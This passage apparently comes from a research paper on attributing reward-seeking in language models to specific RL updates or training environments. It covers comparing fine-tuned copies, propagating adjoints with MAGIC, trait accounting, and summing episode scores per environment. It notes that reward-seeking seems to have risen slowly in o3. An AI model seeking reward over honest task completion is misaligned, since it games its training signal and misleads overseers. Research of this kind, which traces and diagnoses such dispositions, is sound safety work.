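Choosing an attribution target for reward-seeking is difficult because no score for a single completion can measure it. An honest answer might come from a model that seeks reward or from one that doesn't. Soubki and colleagues solved a similar problem for sycophancy by comparing two prompts with different hints and applying the Price equation to each. For reward-seeking, the target would be the difference in promise-breaking between two copies fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Both copies train on fixed documents, so a method such as MAGIC could carry the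 adjoint vector back through each fine-tuning run to that checkpoint, and from there into the reinforcement-learning run.

The run's length is the other obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested single-record predictions over at most five rounds and kept later rollouts fixed. Trait accounting has no such limit, because it starts afresh at every update and errors don't carry over from one estimate to the next. A developer could use it to find the updates in which a trait rose fastest, then unroll only those rounds and a few before them. This window would cover the whole rise of the internal features that leveled off within five updates, but it would miss much of a disposition that builds up slowly, as reward-seeking seems to have done in o3.

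Single episodes may also be too small a unit for explaining a slow rise in reward-seeking. If reward-seeking gains a little in every environment, as van der Weij and colleagues' prediction suggests, deleting any one episode would change almost nothing. First-order scores are additive, so a program could sum them over all episodes from an environment. The developer could then test the total by retraining without that environment.
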